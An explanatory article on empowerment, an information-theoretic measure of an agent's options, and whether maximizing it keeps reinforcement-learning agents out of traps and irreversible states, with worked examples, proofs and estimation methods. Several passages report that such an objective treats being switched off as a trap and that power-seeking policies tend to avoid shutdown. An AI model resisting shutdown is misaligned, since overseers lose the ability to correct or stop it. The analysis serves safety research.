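# Empowerment as a safety objective: does keeping options open keep agents out of traps and irreversible states?

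## What empowerment measures and why it was proposed for safety

Empowerment is an information-theory measure of how much an agent's actions can influence the states it will later observe. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as a robot, a game-playing program or an animal. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced the measure as a goal for agents with no particular task, and machine learning researchers have since proposed it as a safety objective. An agent that has fallen into a pit can influence very little, and one that no longer works can influence nothing. A program designed to keep its empowerment high should therefore avoid pits and collisions even without a list of them.

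Most of the safety work takes place in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. At every time step the agent is in some state, such as a robot's position and speed, and chooses an action. The probabilities of the possible next states, called transition probabilities, depend only on the current state and the action. The agent also receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

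Designers normally write a reward for a specific task, such as 1 for reaching a door and 0 for everything else. This task reward leaves out anything the designer did not think of. If the robot falls down a staircase beside the door, it misses the 1 but receives no other penalty. A program can instead compute a reward from the agent's own situation, regardless of the task. Researchers call this an intrinsic reward, and empowerment is one candidate.

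### From mutual information to empowerment

The definition of empowerment treats the world as a communication channel. The channel's input is the agent's sequence of actions, and its output is the state the agent observes some steps later. Walls, momentum and noise affect which state results from those actions. Information theory can be used to measure how much information about the actions the observed state contains.

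Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If A is the sequence of actions, S′ the later state, and H stands for entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, then

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

The first term is large when many different states might follow. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets the formula as a preference for both diverse futures and predictable results. Subtracting the second term removes any variety that comes from chance. For example, a gambler at a roulette wheel faces 37 or 38 possible outcomes but controls none of them, so they add nothing to the gambler's empowerment.

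Mutual information also depends on habit. An agent that always turns left sends no information, even if it could have turned right. Channel capacity removes that dependence: it is the largest mutual information between a channel's input and output over all ways of choosing the input. Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as this capacity. For an agent in state s,

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

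where a stands for a sequence of n actions, p(a) for a probability distribution over such sequences, and S′ for the state observed after the last of them. The number n is the horizon. The result comes out in bits if the logarithms have base 2, and in nats if they are natural logarithms.

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable end states the agent can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive this in *Empowerment*. Each action sequence has one result, so no uncertainty remains once the actions are known, and H(S′ | A) is zero. That leaves only H(S′) to maximize, and it is largest when all the reachable end states are equally likely.

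If a robot's action sequences can bring it from its cell in a grid to 8 different end states, its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the cell is sealed so that every sequence leaves the robot's position and condition unchanged, only one end state remains, and its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. This is true even if the robot has as many motors and buttons as before, because empowerment counts distinct results, not actions. On an open grid where an agent can step in four directions or stay put, there are 3,125 different five-step sequences, but they end in only 61 different cells, which gives 5.93 bits. Because the measure is logarithmic, each halving of the options lowers empowerment by one bit, so losing the last alternative, by going from two end states to one, lowers it no more than going from 1,024 to 512.

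Randomness in the outcomes of actions lowers empowerment even when every end state remains reachable. Suppose a robot can choose between left and right, but its wheels slip and one time in ten it goes the other way. It can still reach both places, but its empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. If the wheels slip half the time, empowerment is zero. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) describe the measure in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* as the logarithm of the *effective* number of successor states, which is about 1.4 for the robot that slips one time in ten.

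Empowerment also depends heavily on what the agent observes. In one of their 2005 experiments, Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the open grid and let the agent push it. When the agent's sensor reported the box's position as well as its own, five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits near it, because ending in the same cell with the box in a different place counted as a different end state. When the sensor left out the box, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. A change that the agent cannot observe does not affect its empowerment, which is a problem for using the measure to protect the agent's surroundings.

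The horizon similarly limits empowerment in time. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes it as the measure's foresight. Only features that the agent's actions can reach within n steps affect the value, so a cliff twenty steps away does not affect five-step empowerment. A longer horizon includes more features, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with n, and in large or continuous worlds a program can only estimate the result.

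### Measuring empowerment and seeking it

The program uses the distribution p(a) that attains the maximum only to compute the empowerment of the present state. A separate policy chooses the robot's actions and steers towards states with high empowerment. For the robot with 8 end states, p(a) gives each end state a probability of one in eight, and one of them may be the bottom of a stairwell. This does not mean the robot will go down the stairwell one time in eight, because the policy does not draw its actions from p(a).

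*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the distribution used to measure empowerment from the policy the agent follows. The distribution maximizes mutual information from a single state, while the policy maximizes the expected total empowerment along the agent's path. The simplest such policy moves to whichever neighbouring state has the highest empowerment. Others are learned through ordinary reinforcement learning with empowerment as the reward.

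In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) use a hiker on a mountain to illustrate the difference between potential empowerment, which is the capacity defined above, and effective empowerment, which is the information that actually flows from choices to outcomes. A hiker who seeks states with high potential empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, because every trail down begins at the peak. A hiker who maximizes effective empowerment walks down, by a different trail each time. Most large-scale systems that learn sets of skills by maximizing mutual information optimize effective empowerment, although their makers sometimes just call the goal empowerment.

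An agent that seeks empowered states keeps its options open, while one trained with a skill-learning method uses them up, including any that it can use only once. For safety these behaviors are close to opposites, so an experiment on one kind of agent is weak evidence about the other. The distinction is not always sharp. In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out that standard empowerment controllers probe the world with one set of imaginary actions and then act with another. Their controller instead measures empowerment around the action sequence it is about to start, so the result describes a planned path as much as a state.

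### Preparedness, and zero as death

The original motive was biological. In the 2005 companion paper, *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv begin by observing that a single wrong action can kill an animal. Evolution can select against such actions, but populations are small and selection comes too late to help the individual. An animal would do better with a signal it could use while alive. The paper's examples are the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account. Each is specific to one way of life, but in every case a higher level lets the individual do more. Othello players had found a similar measure in "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. Other things being equal, more mobility is better. Empowerment was meant to generalize these measures, and its inventors summed it up as "everything else being equal,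 keep your options open."

Salge and colleagues call the idea behind empowerment preparedness. For example, most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Jung and colleagues give the similar example of a goalkeeper who waits for a penalty kick in the middle of the goal, where the most saves are possible. These examples appeal to intuition, and Salge and colleagues acknowledge that work on empowerment has not yet settled the hypotheses that inspired it.

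Klyubin and colleagues linked empowerment to survival in a footnote to their 2005 paper. Their maze contained no predators, but they remarked that one could add a predator by assuming that all actions have the same effect once the agent is dead. Empowerment then drops to zero on capture. Salge and colleagues made the stronger claim that zero empowerment is equivalent to death under this measure, so an agent that maximizes empowerment has a natural drive to avoid dying.

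"Equivalent" is too strong. A patient under anaesthetic has no influence over the next hour but is still alive, and the robot in the sealed cell may be working perfectly. Death, for its part, gives zero empowerment only because the modeller chose to represent it that way. Jung and colleagues unintentionally show what can happen when the modeller chooses differently. They computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a small grid, where delivering the passenger ended the episode and returned the taxi to the centre. Empowerment rose near the passenger's destination, partly because the jump to the centre was another outcome the taxi could bring about. If a simulator returned a car to the start after a crash, crashing could count as an option too.

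### The safety proposal

Around 2019, researchers extended the idea from survival to engineering. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) includes a short passage on the safety of reinforcement-learning agents, which Zhao and colleagues repeat almost unchanged. In that passage, a state is intrinsically safe for an agent when the agent's actions can bring about a wide variety of future states, because the agent can then still act to prevent an undesirable one. By this definition, the higher the empowerment, the safer the agent. *C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026), a collision-avoidance method for robots and drones, turns the idea into a threshold, counting a state as safe if the capacity from controls to later states is large enough.

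Empowerment is attractive for safety because nobody has to list the dangers. A narrow passage scores low because the walls cut off most movements. The same spot scores even lower for a drone already flying fast towards a wall, since few of its possible paths avoid the collision. A rule based on position alone would miss that difference. The method still requires some knowledge of danger. The simulator that Daubt and Redder use must be able to tell a path that ends in a collision from one that does not, so the designer still has to decide what counts as the end of a path.

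The argument's weak point is that empowerment doesn't measure how good the possible futures are, and having many of them helps prevent a bad one only if some of the others are good. For example, a car sliding on ice above a ravine might stop in any of a hundred distinguishable places, all in the ravine. Ji and colleagues prove a limited link between empowerment and reward. In worlds with finitely many states, a state's empowerment sets a lower bound on how well the agent can adapt to a reward revealed later, provided that the reward is equally likely to point in any direction. If some directions are more likely than others, the guarantee fails, and a highly empowered state may not help at all. Safety seems to be this unequal case, because a few outcomes are terrible, people know roughly which ones, and the agent needs the particular options that avoid them.

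### What "safe" can mean

"Safe" may refer to avoiding any of several kinds of failure, and the evidence about empowerment differs for each. A warehouse robot, for example, can get stuck between two shelves, crush a crate beyond repair, or enter an area reserved for people and leave without touching anyone.

Researchers designed empowerment to keep agents from getting wedged. The gap between the shelves is a trap, meaning a state, or closed group of states, that the agent cannot leave and in which it can do little or nothing. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment inherently discourages behaviour that leaves a robot stuck. Proofs, small calculations and most of the simulations address this kind of failure, and the open question is under what conditions traps have low empowerment.

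Crushing the crate is an irreversible transition, a change after which the earlier state can no longer be reached. If the crate blocked the aisle, crushing it would open a path and raise the robot's empowerment, because the measure counts the robot's options rather than those of the crate's owner. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) placed a simulated agent in a Minecraft-like world of blocks. With empowerment as its only motive, the agent rebuilt the world to suit its own body and abilities. The paper treats this as a success because intelligent animals do the same, but an owner of the blocks is unlikely to want it. Pole-balancing experiments can't show whether empowerment prevents this kind of damage, because a pole on a cart has nothing around it to damage.

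An explicit safety constraint is a stated limit that the agent must respect whatever the reward. Control barrier functions enforce such limits by keeping a system within states that the designer has declared safe. Shielding checks the agent's intended actions against a written specification; *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) extends these checks from single actions to whole stretches of behaviour. Empowerment sets no such limit. Zhao and colleagues multiply it by a weight β and add it to the reward for reaching a goal, so a large enough goal reward can outweigh it. Daubt and Redder state that their agent may enter any state and only earns more reward where it has room to manoeuvre. They offer the method as an addition to hard constraints and leave a direct comparison with control barrier functions to future work.

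## What can be proved about traps and irreversible moves

In worlds small enough to calculate by hand, we can work out exactly which traps have low empowerment. Under certain conditions, an agent that maximizes empowerment never makes an irreversible move while it has an alternative. Few real machines meet those conditions, and when they don't hold, the agent can enter a trap.

### Three states and a trap

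Jung and colleagues calculate empowerment for a world with three states and two actions, A and D. State 3 is a trap because both actions leave the agent there. In state 2, A keeps the agent in place and D moves it into the trap. In state 1, A keeps the agent in place with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves it to state 2, while D moves it to state 2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise into the trap. The agent can never return to a state it has left.

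The table gives the effective number of end states, so a value of 2 means 1 bit and a value of 1 means 0 bits. The last row shows state 2 again, for an agent that picks its actions at random instead of in the way that maximizes mutual information.

| | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1.71 | 2.17 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| State 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
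| State 3 (trap) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| State 2, random actions | 2 | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.26 | 1.14 |

The trap (state 3) has zero empowerment at every horizon, as the safety proposal requires. State 2 keeps two effective choices at every horizon, which are to stay or to fall into the trap. Empowerment counts these two equally, although only one of the 32 possible five-step sequences, AAAAA, avoids the trap.

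An empowerment-seeking policy still chooses A every time, since state 2 has 1 bit of empowerment and state 3 has none. But the value of state 2 doesn't show that a single wrong action there leads to disaster.

The last row shows why Jung and colleagues use channel capacity. Of the 32 five-step action sequences from state 2, 31 end in the trap, so under random actions state 2 scores almost as low as state 3. Jung and colleagues also describe a state with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same result. Random actions there carry only about 0.08 bits, but the capacity is 1 bit because the agent can choose between two outcomes. Capacity suits an agent that reliably takes the action it intends. For a learner that still tries things at random, the lower random-action value would be the better warning, because from state 2 it survives five steps only once in 32 tries.

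A short horizon can lead an agent to risk the trap, as state 1 shows. State 1 has lower one-step empowerment than state 2 only because noise makes the results of its two actions harder to tell apart. If an agent in state 1 chooses whichever action leads to the higher expected one-step empowerment, the transition probabilities imply that it will choose D over A by a margin of less than a thousandth of a bit, even though D has a one-in-five chance of putting it in the trap immediately. With a horizon of two to five steps, it clearly prefers A.

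### When irreversible moves never pay

Empowerment does all that its supporters hope in a favourable case, where the world is deterministic with finitely many states and the agent can wait anywhere without anything changing. The horizon must also be long enough for the agent to get from any state to every state reachable from it. With N states, N − 1 steps are always enough.

Let the reachable set R(s) be all the states the agent can get to from s, including s itself. An agent that reaches a state early can wait there for the remaining steps, so its possible end states are exactly the members of R(s). Its empowerment is the logarithm of their number.

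Suppose the agent moves from s to a neighbouring state s′. It could already reach every state in R(s′) from s by going through s′. So R(s′) lies inside R(s), and no move increases empowerment. If the move is irreversible, s belongs to R(s) but not to R(s′), so R(s′) is smaller and empowerment falls. If the agent can go back, it can reach the same states from both s and s′, and empowerment stays the same.

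An agent that never accepts a fall in empowerment will therefore never make an irreversible move or enter a trap, and nobody has to list the traps for this to hold. The argument also covers large traps. A fenced field of 50 cells has an empowerment of 5.6 bits, which is more than many other places have. But empowerment is higher at the gate just outside the field, because an agent there can reach all 50 cells and the gate itself.

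An agent that keeps its options open also avoids useful irreversible moves. Welding a joint, cutting a loaf and posting a letter all shrink the set of states it can reach. Letting someone switch the agent off for good shrinks that set to a single state, so by this argument shutdown is also a trap.

The size of each loss is also unrelated to its importance. Suppose an agent is in a room with several objects that it can break but not repair. Each intact object doubles the number of reachable states, so breaking one lowers empowerment by exactly one bit, whether it is a paper cup or a Ming vase. If the agent could tear a sheet of paper into any of 15 distinguishable shapes, tearing it would lower empowerment by four bits, because the sheet had 16 possible states before and has only one afterward.

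The lost bit measures the agent's lost ability to break the vase later, not the damage to the vase. Permanently sealing the vase in a steel case would reduce empowerment by exactly as much as smashing it, because either way the vase can no longer change state.

Real machines rarely meet the conditions. A robot whose battery drains while it stands still cannot wait without losing options, so the best it can do is choose the smallest loss. Long horizons also make empowerment hard to compute, because five actions give more than 30 billion sequences of 15 steps. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that a program cannot build up a state's empowerment from the values of neighbouring states, as it can with expected reward, and has to solve each state as a separate problem. In a deterministic world, a simple search can list the reachable states without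 trying every sequence, but this shortcut doesn't work when there is noise.

If the horizon is long enough to cover everything the agent can reach, empowerment is also the same in all states the agent can move back and forth between. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) found that 32-step empowerment was nearly the same everywhere in a small grid world. They treat this as a defect. So do Salge and colleagues, who call it the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" because an agent that can do anything from anywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another. It is less of a defect for safety, because empowerment still drops at every irreversible step. But researchers who want empowerment to generate interesting behaviour choose short horizons, for which the guarantee does not hold.

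### What a short horizon hides

Salge and colleagues point out that at a horizon of one step, an agent locked in a room whose walls are one step away has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. Both can move in four directions or stay put. A longer horizon would distinguish the two agents, but empowerment at any fixed horizon doesn't reflect constraints that lie beyond it.

For example, this can reverse the agent's choice at a one-way door. Suppose the door leads from a room of 2 by 2 cells into the middle of one wall of a room of 10 by 10 cells, and the agent stands in the small room next to the door. It can step in four directions or wait. Before crossing, it can end up in either room. After crossing, it can no longer reach the small room but has one more step to use in the large one.

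| Horizon | End states before crossing | End states after crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 13 | 16 |
| 12 | 95 | 96 |
| 13 | 100 | 99 |
| 15 | 104 | 100 |

At a horizon of 3, the agent next to the door can reach 13 cells, all 4 in the small room and 9 in the large one. From the other side it can reach 16, so it crosses, as it does at every horizon from 2 to 12. The loss of the small room outweighs the head start in the large one only at horizons of 13 or more. From 15 steps on, the table gives the sizes of the true reachable sets, which are 104 cells before crossing and 100 after.

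Even then the difference is only 0.06 bits, so if a designer added empowerment to a task reward, almost any task reward would outweigh it. If the door led from the large room into the small one instead, crossing would reduce empowerment by 4.7 bits.

A short horizon can attract an agent to a larger room, which may be harmless, but it can also attract the agent to a place it can never leave. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* warns that an agent may become stuck on a switch with very many settings, since it offers immediate and predictable control. Suppose a closet that the agent can enter but not leave contains a dial with 1,000 settings, and the agent can turn the dial to any setting in one step. Inside the closet, the agent has about 10 bits of empowerment at any horizon, compared with 5.93 bits on an open grid at a five-step horizon. With a horizon long enough to reach every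 state, an agent outside the closet would have more empowerment than one inside, because it could reach all the dial settings as well as the states outside.

Empowerment measured over a short horizon sometimes carries information about the whole world. In the 10 by 10 maze from the original empowerment experiments, cells with high five-step empowerment also tended to be close, on average, to all the other cells. Salge and colleagues report similar correlations in other small worlds. They also say that nobody has characterized, even partially, the worlds in which this holds, and that it fails when distant regions follow different rules. Dangerous places are often in such regions, so a short horizon may not be enough to detect them.

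### Options the agent can use only once

The favourable case also assumes that the agent can wait. Suppose instead that a robot is on a collapsing bridge and must jump to either a ledge or a safe spot. The ledge will crumble after one step, and the robot will fall into one of eight separate pits. It can choose which pit, but it can never climb out. The safe spot has two cells, and the robot can move between them indefinitely.

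The ledge has eight end states, so its empowerment is 3 bits. The safe spot has two, which makes 1 bit. A robot that simply goes where empowerment is highest jumps to the ledge. A longer horizon does not help, because the robot will be in one of eight different pits after a thousand steps just as it was after one. (If its sensors could not tell the pits apart, the ledge would have zero empowerment and the robot would avoid it.)

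Adding up empowerment over time does help. The ledge is worth 3 bits once and nothing afterwards, while the safe spot is worth 1 bit at every step, so its total passes the ledge's at the fourth step. If each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, as is usual in reinforcement learning, the safe spot totals 1/(1 − γ) bits, which is more than 3 whenever γ is above two thirds. With γ = 0.99 the total is 100 bits, and a ledge would need more than 2¹⁰⁰ distinguishable pits to exceed that.

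This happens when a learning algorithm receives empowerment as its reward at every step, as in the training method of Schneider and colleagues. They also propose discounted empowerment, which sums a single state's empowerment over many horizons, giving longer horizons less weight. They designed it to prepare agents for later tasks and to avoid having to pick a horizon. It would not help with the ledge, which outscores the safe spot 3 to 1 at every horizon. At the one-way door, if each extra step of horizon multiplies the weight by 0.9, the short horizons outweigh the long ones and the agent still crosses.

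Summing short-horizon empowerment over time does not replace a long horizon either. If the agent at the one-way door adds up three-step empowerment along its path, it has even more reason to cross, since the middle of the large room offers 25 end states at every step and the small room never offers more than 13. Short horizons can also miss some kinds of control. In an example from *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent presses one of two buttons, twice. The display reacts only after the second press, when it shows whether the two presses differed. Together the presses fully control the display, so two-step empowerment is 1 bit. But neither press has a visible effect by itself, so one-step empowerment adds up to zero for an agent that does not remember its first press. If a cell door worked like this display, the cell would count as a trap under one-step empowerment.

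### Turner's objections and POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) make the best-known theoretical criticism of empowerment in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They object that the choice of horizon is arbitrary and does not depend on how much the agent discounts later rewards. They also give small worlds in which empowerment seems to misjudge how much control an agent has.

In one of these, empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even. The same is true at a hub with two rooms if the agent has to move at every step. Its empowerment at the hub is 1 bit for an odd number of steps, because it can end in either room, and 0 bits for an even number, because it always ends back at the hub. The value keeps alternating as the horizon grows. Letting the agent wait removes the problem, which is one reason the favourable case requires that waiting be allowed.

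Their other example compares two states with equal empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over what happens on the way. Suppose two airports have flights to the same two stopovers, and travellers continue from there to the same two destinations. Travellers from the first airport can reach only one destination from each stopover, and a different one from each, while travellers from the second can reach both destinations from either stopover. From either airport, a traveller can reach two places after one flight and two after two flights, so empowerment is 1 bit at both horizons. But only travellers from the second airport can choose any combination of stopover and destination.

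This is a fair criticism of empowerment as a measure of control, but it matters less for avoiding traps, because the sum of one-step empowerment along the route already differs between the two airports. Travellers from both airports have 1 bit at the start, but at the stopover a traveller from the first has none, while a traveller from the second still has 1 bit.

Turner and colleagues propose another measure, POWER, which starts from goals instead of information. It is the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well the agent could do from a given state:

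POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a randomly drawn reward function, V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could collect from s under R, and E is the average over draws of R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't control where it starts, and the fraction converts the total to an average per step. The discount factor γ takes the place of the horizon, and POWER always converges as γ approaches 1.

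If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can go to the best of k states in one step and remain there has a POWER of k/(k + 1). An agent stuck in a single state has a POWER of 1/2 rather than 0, because that state may have a high reward. Turner and colleagues also prove that if an agent can step from one state to another and back, the two states have nearly equal POWER when γ is close to 1. POWER, like empowerment with a covering horizon, therefore barely varies among states connected by reversible moves.

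POWER also shares a weakness with empowerment. At the collapsing bridge, it too is higher on the ledge, by 8/9 to 2/3, because eight pits give eight chances that a random goal rewards one of them. This fits one of the paper's main results, that agents maximizing their average reward tend to head towards larger sets of final states.

POWER assumes that the agent always finds the best action, however well hidden. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this leads to another odd result. A person could pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that the person has the power to win. Empowerment makes the same assumption, which Jung and colleagues count as a strength in their example of 100 actions. For safety it is a weakness, because a cell with a million-digit lock scores as if the agent knew the code. Turner and colleagues propose averaging over what the agent would actually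 achieve with the policies it knows.

Turner and colleagues developed POWER to study a danger, not as an objective for agents to maximize. They prove that in many environments, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions, and that this often includes avoiding shutdown. They fear that this tendency will arise by accident, and an empowerment reward would build it in deliberately.

They also suggest changing empowerment to measure the capacity between the agent's actions and its whole trajectory, instead of the end state alone. In a deterministic world, this amounts to counting distinguishable paths. The second airport then scores higher than the first, because it has four routes instead of two. In the collapsing bridge example, the safe spot scores higher than the ledge at any horizon of four steps or more. The ledge still has only eight paths, while the number of paths at the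 safe spot doubles with every step.

But the result about irreversible moves no longer holds if we count paths. The number of paths grows by a factor of about 4.8 per step in the 10 by 10 room and 3 in the 2 by 2 room, so an agent that delays crossing the one-way door spends time where the number of paths grows more slowly. At long horizons, crossing immediately is worth about 1.7 bits more than standing at the door, so the agent permanently gives up the small room. The next table compares the measures on both problems.

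| Measure | One-way door | Collapsing bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Three-step empowerment | Crosses | Ledge |
| 15-step empowerment | Stays | Ledge |
| Three-step empowerment, summed over time | Crosses | Safe spot |
| 15-step empowerment, summed over time | Stays | Safe spot |
| Number of paths, long horizon | Crosses | Safe spot |
| POWER, γ close to 1 | Stays | Ledge |

Only long-horizon empowerment summed over time avoids both the irreversible move and the pits. The horizon has to be long enough to cover what the agent would lose, and the sum has to include what happens after the agent has used an option. This version takes the most computation because it requires calculating long-horizon empowerment for every state along the path.

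### Agents that watch where they are going

The calculations so far use open-loop empowerment, in which the whole action sequence is fixed in advance. In closed-loop empowerment, each action can depend on what the agent has observed since it started. The two are equal in a deterministic world, because an agent that knows the rules learns nothing from its observations, but they can differ greatly when there is noise.

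*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) uses a grid world to show why an agent may need to observe its position to avoid a trap. A narrow, safe corridor leads into an open square laid out like a checkerboard. On half of the square's cells the agent may move only left or right, and on the other half only up or down. Any other action, including standing still, sends it to a corner from which it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Permitted moves sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was, so an agent that commits to a sequence of actions in advance soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on and falls into the trap. An agent that observes its position before each action can move around the square safely forever.

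Gregor and colleagues computed exact open-loop empowerment for sequences of one to six steps. The square had low empowerment, and longer sequences made this underestimate worse by lowering it further. An agent following this measure would stay in the corridor. They then trained an agent on a closed-loop version. It learned a set of options, which are policies that choose each action based on the current state and eventually stop. The reward was high when an observer could tell from the final state which option the agent had followed. This agent learned to travel to different parts of the square.

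Three years earlier, Salge and colleagues had guessed that feedback would make little difference in most worlds, and the checkerboard is a clear exception. It is less clear which measure is safer. The open-loop value underestimates what a careful agent can do, but it keeps the agent away from a place where a single error is disastrous. The closed-loop value is accurate only while the sensors work and the agent makes no mistakes, and an agent with a faulty position sensor would be better off in the corridor.

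The checkerboard also shows an advantage of empowerment over counting reachable states. The corner is not strictly a trap, because the agent will eventually escape, and it can reach the same states from there as from any other cell. But empowerment at a modest horizon is very low in the corner, as it should be, because the agent will probably be stuck there for a long time.

Closed-loop empowerment needs a different formula. Ordinary mutual information has no direction, which causes trouble once observations can influence actions. For instance, a weathervane's position shares a lot of information with the wind a minute later, because the wind is usually still blowing the same way, but the weathervane has no influence on the wind. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, solved the problem with directed information, a quantity from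 communication theory that counts influence in one direction only. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, adopt the same approach. For actions A₁ to Aₙ and observations O₁ to Oₙ, directed information is

I(A → O) = Σᵢ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how much information the actions up to step i provide about the new observation, beyond what the earlier observations provide. Closed-loop empowerment is the largest value this sum can take across all the ways the agent might respond to what it sees. The weathervane scores zero because its position adds no information about the next wind reading beyond what the earlier readings provide.

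The formula adds up influence over every observation along the way, so in a deterministic world it amounts to counting paths, and an agent that maximizes it would go through the one-way door. Abel and colleagues generalize directed information to relate any stretch of actions to any stretch of observations. But choosing only the last observation does not recover the original measure, because the formula still takes the earlier observations as known. In a deterministic world that the agent observes fully, it then captures only the effect of the last action. The options of Gregor and colleagues are closer to what the reachable-set argument needs, because they allow feedback but count only where the agent ends up.

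Abel and colleagues also prove that empowerment can conflict with what they call plasticity, the extent to which observations shape the agent's actions. On the checkerboard, a careful agent's position determines whether it moves vertically or horizontally. Only two of its five actions are safe at any moment, so it has one bit of free choice per step and could gain more only by ignoring its observations.

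### Noise without danger

An agent can have low empowerment without being in a trap. Capdepuy distinguishes two ways empowerment can fall to zero. In one, every action leads to the same observation, as at the bottom of a pit. In the other, the observations are random and do not depend on the agent's actions, as at a roulette wheel. An agent facing such randomness may be able to reach every state in its world repeatedly, without permanently losing access to any of them.

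Partial noise, like that of the robot with slipping wheels, can make a harmless place score below a confining one. For example, suppose a hall has eight cells and a moving floor. When the agent names a cell, the floor takes it there half the time and otherwise takes it to a cell picked at random from all eight. Nothing in the hall is irreversible, yet its empowerment is only 0.78 bits. A longer horizon does not raise this, because the agent's final position depends only on its last request. A locked closet with two cells, where the agent's moves always succeed, has 1 bit, so an agent that maximizes empowerment would choose the closet if it had to pick one permanently.

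## How empowerment is estimated, and how accurate the estimates are

A robot's control program usually has no list of transition probabilities like those in the examples so far, so it has to estimate empowerment. Researchers usually judge an estimator by mapping the empowerment value it gives each state, called the empowerment landscape, and checking whether the peaks are in the right places. The low points matter more for safety, but researchers have tested them much less.

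### The exact calculation

The standard way to compute channel capacity is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It requires p(s′ | a), the probability that action sequence a leads from the present state to end state s′, for every sequence and every end state. The program begins by giving all sequences the same probability p(a). It then repeats three steps:

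1. It computes how likely each end state is overall: p(s′) = Σ p(a) p(s′ | a), summed over all sequences.
2. It scores each sequence by how much its results differ from that overall distribution: d(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)], summed over all end states.
3. It makes high-scoring sequences more likely: new p(a) = p(a) × 2^d(a) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

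The average score, Σ p(a) d(a), is the current estimate of empowerment in bits. The program stops when another round barely changes it.

In state 2 of the three-state world, with a two-step horizon, the sequence AA keeps the agent in place, while AD, DA and DD all end in the trap. If the four sequences are equally likely, the agent stays in place one time in four. AA therefore scores log₂ 4, or 2 bits, the other three each score log₂ (4/3), or 0.415 bits, and the average is 0.81 bits. The update multiplies the probability of AA by 4 and the others by 4/3. After rescaling, the probability of AA is 1/2 and the others are 1/6 each. Both end states are now equally likely, and the estimate is exactly 1 bit.

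*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows that one update is always enough in a deterministic world. The update divides each action sequence's probability by the number of sequences that lead to the same end state, which makes all reachable end states equally likely.

Noise makes more rounds necessary. In state 1 of the same world, where both actions have uncertain results, the algorithm gives these values for a one-step horizon, with scores and estimates in bits:

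| Updates | p(A) | p(D) | Score of A | Score of D | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.683 | 0.864 | 0.7735 |
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.760 | 0.792 | 0.7769 |
| 2 | 0.463 | 0.537 | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.7770 |

The result, 0.777 bits, corresponds to the 1.71 effective end states in the earlier table. The algorithm also bounds its own error, because the true capacity always lies between the average score and the highest score. After two updates, the capacity is between 0.777 and 0.779 bits. The learned estimators that researchers use for larger worlds don't provide such bounds.

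The drawback is the amount of computation, because each round goes through every action sequence. With N actions and a horizon of K steps, there are N^K sequences, which is almost 10 million for five actions and ten steps. Mohamed and Rezende put the computation at N^K × S² for a world with S states, and S can also be very large. If the agent perceives the world through a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible images, a number with 121 digits.

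### Continuous worlds and learned models

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so the sum over end states becomes an integral, which Jung and colleagues approximate by Monte Carlo sampling. For each action sequence, they draw 200 end states from the predicted distribution and average the score over them. Because the program compares every sequence with every other one, the computation grows with the square of the number of sequences, N^K. Their simulated pendulum has five actions and a three-step horizon, giving 125 sequences. Doubling the horizon would multiply the computation by more than 15,000. For some harder tasks, they held each action for four simulation steps, which extends the horizon with little extra computation but leaves out any manoeuvre that needs a quicker change of action.

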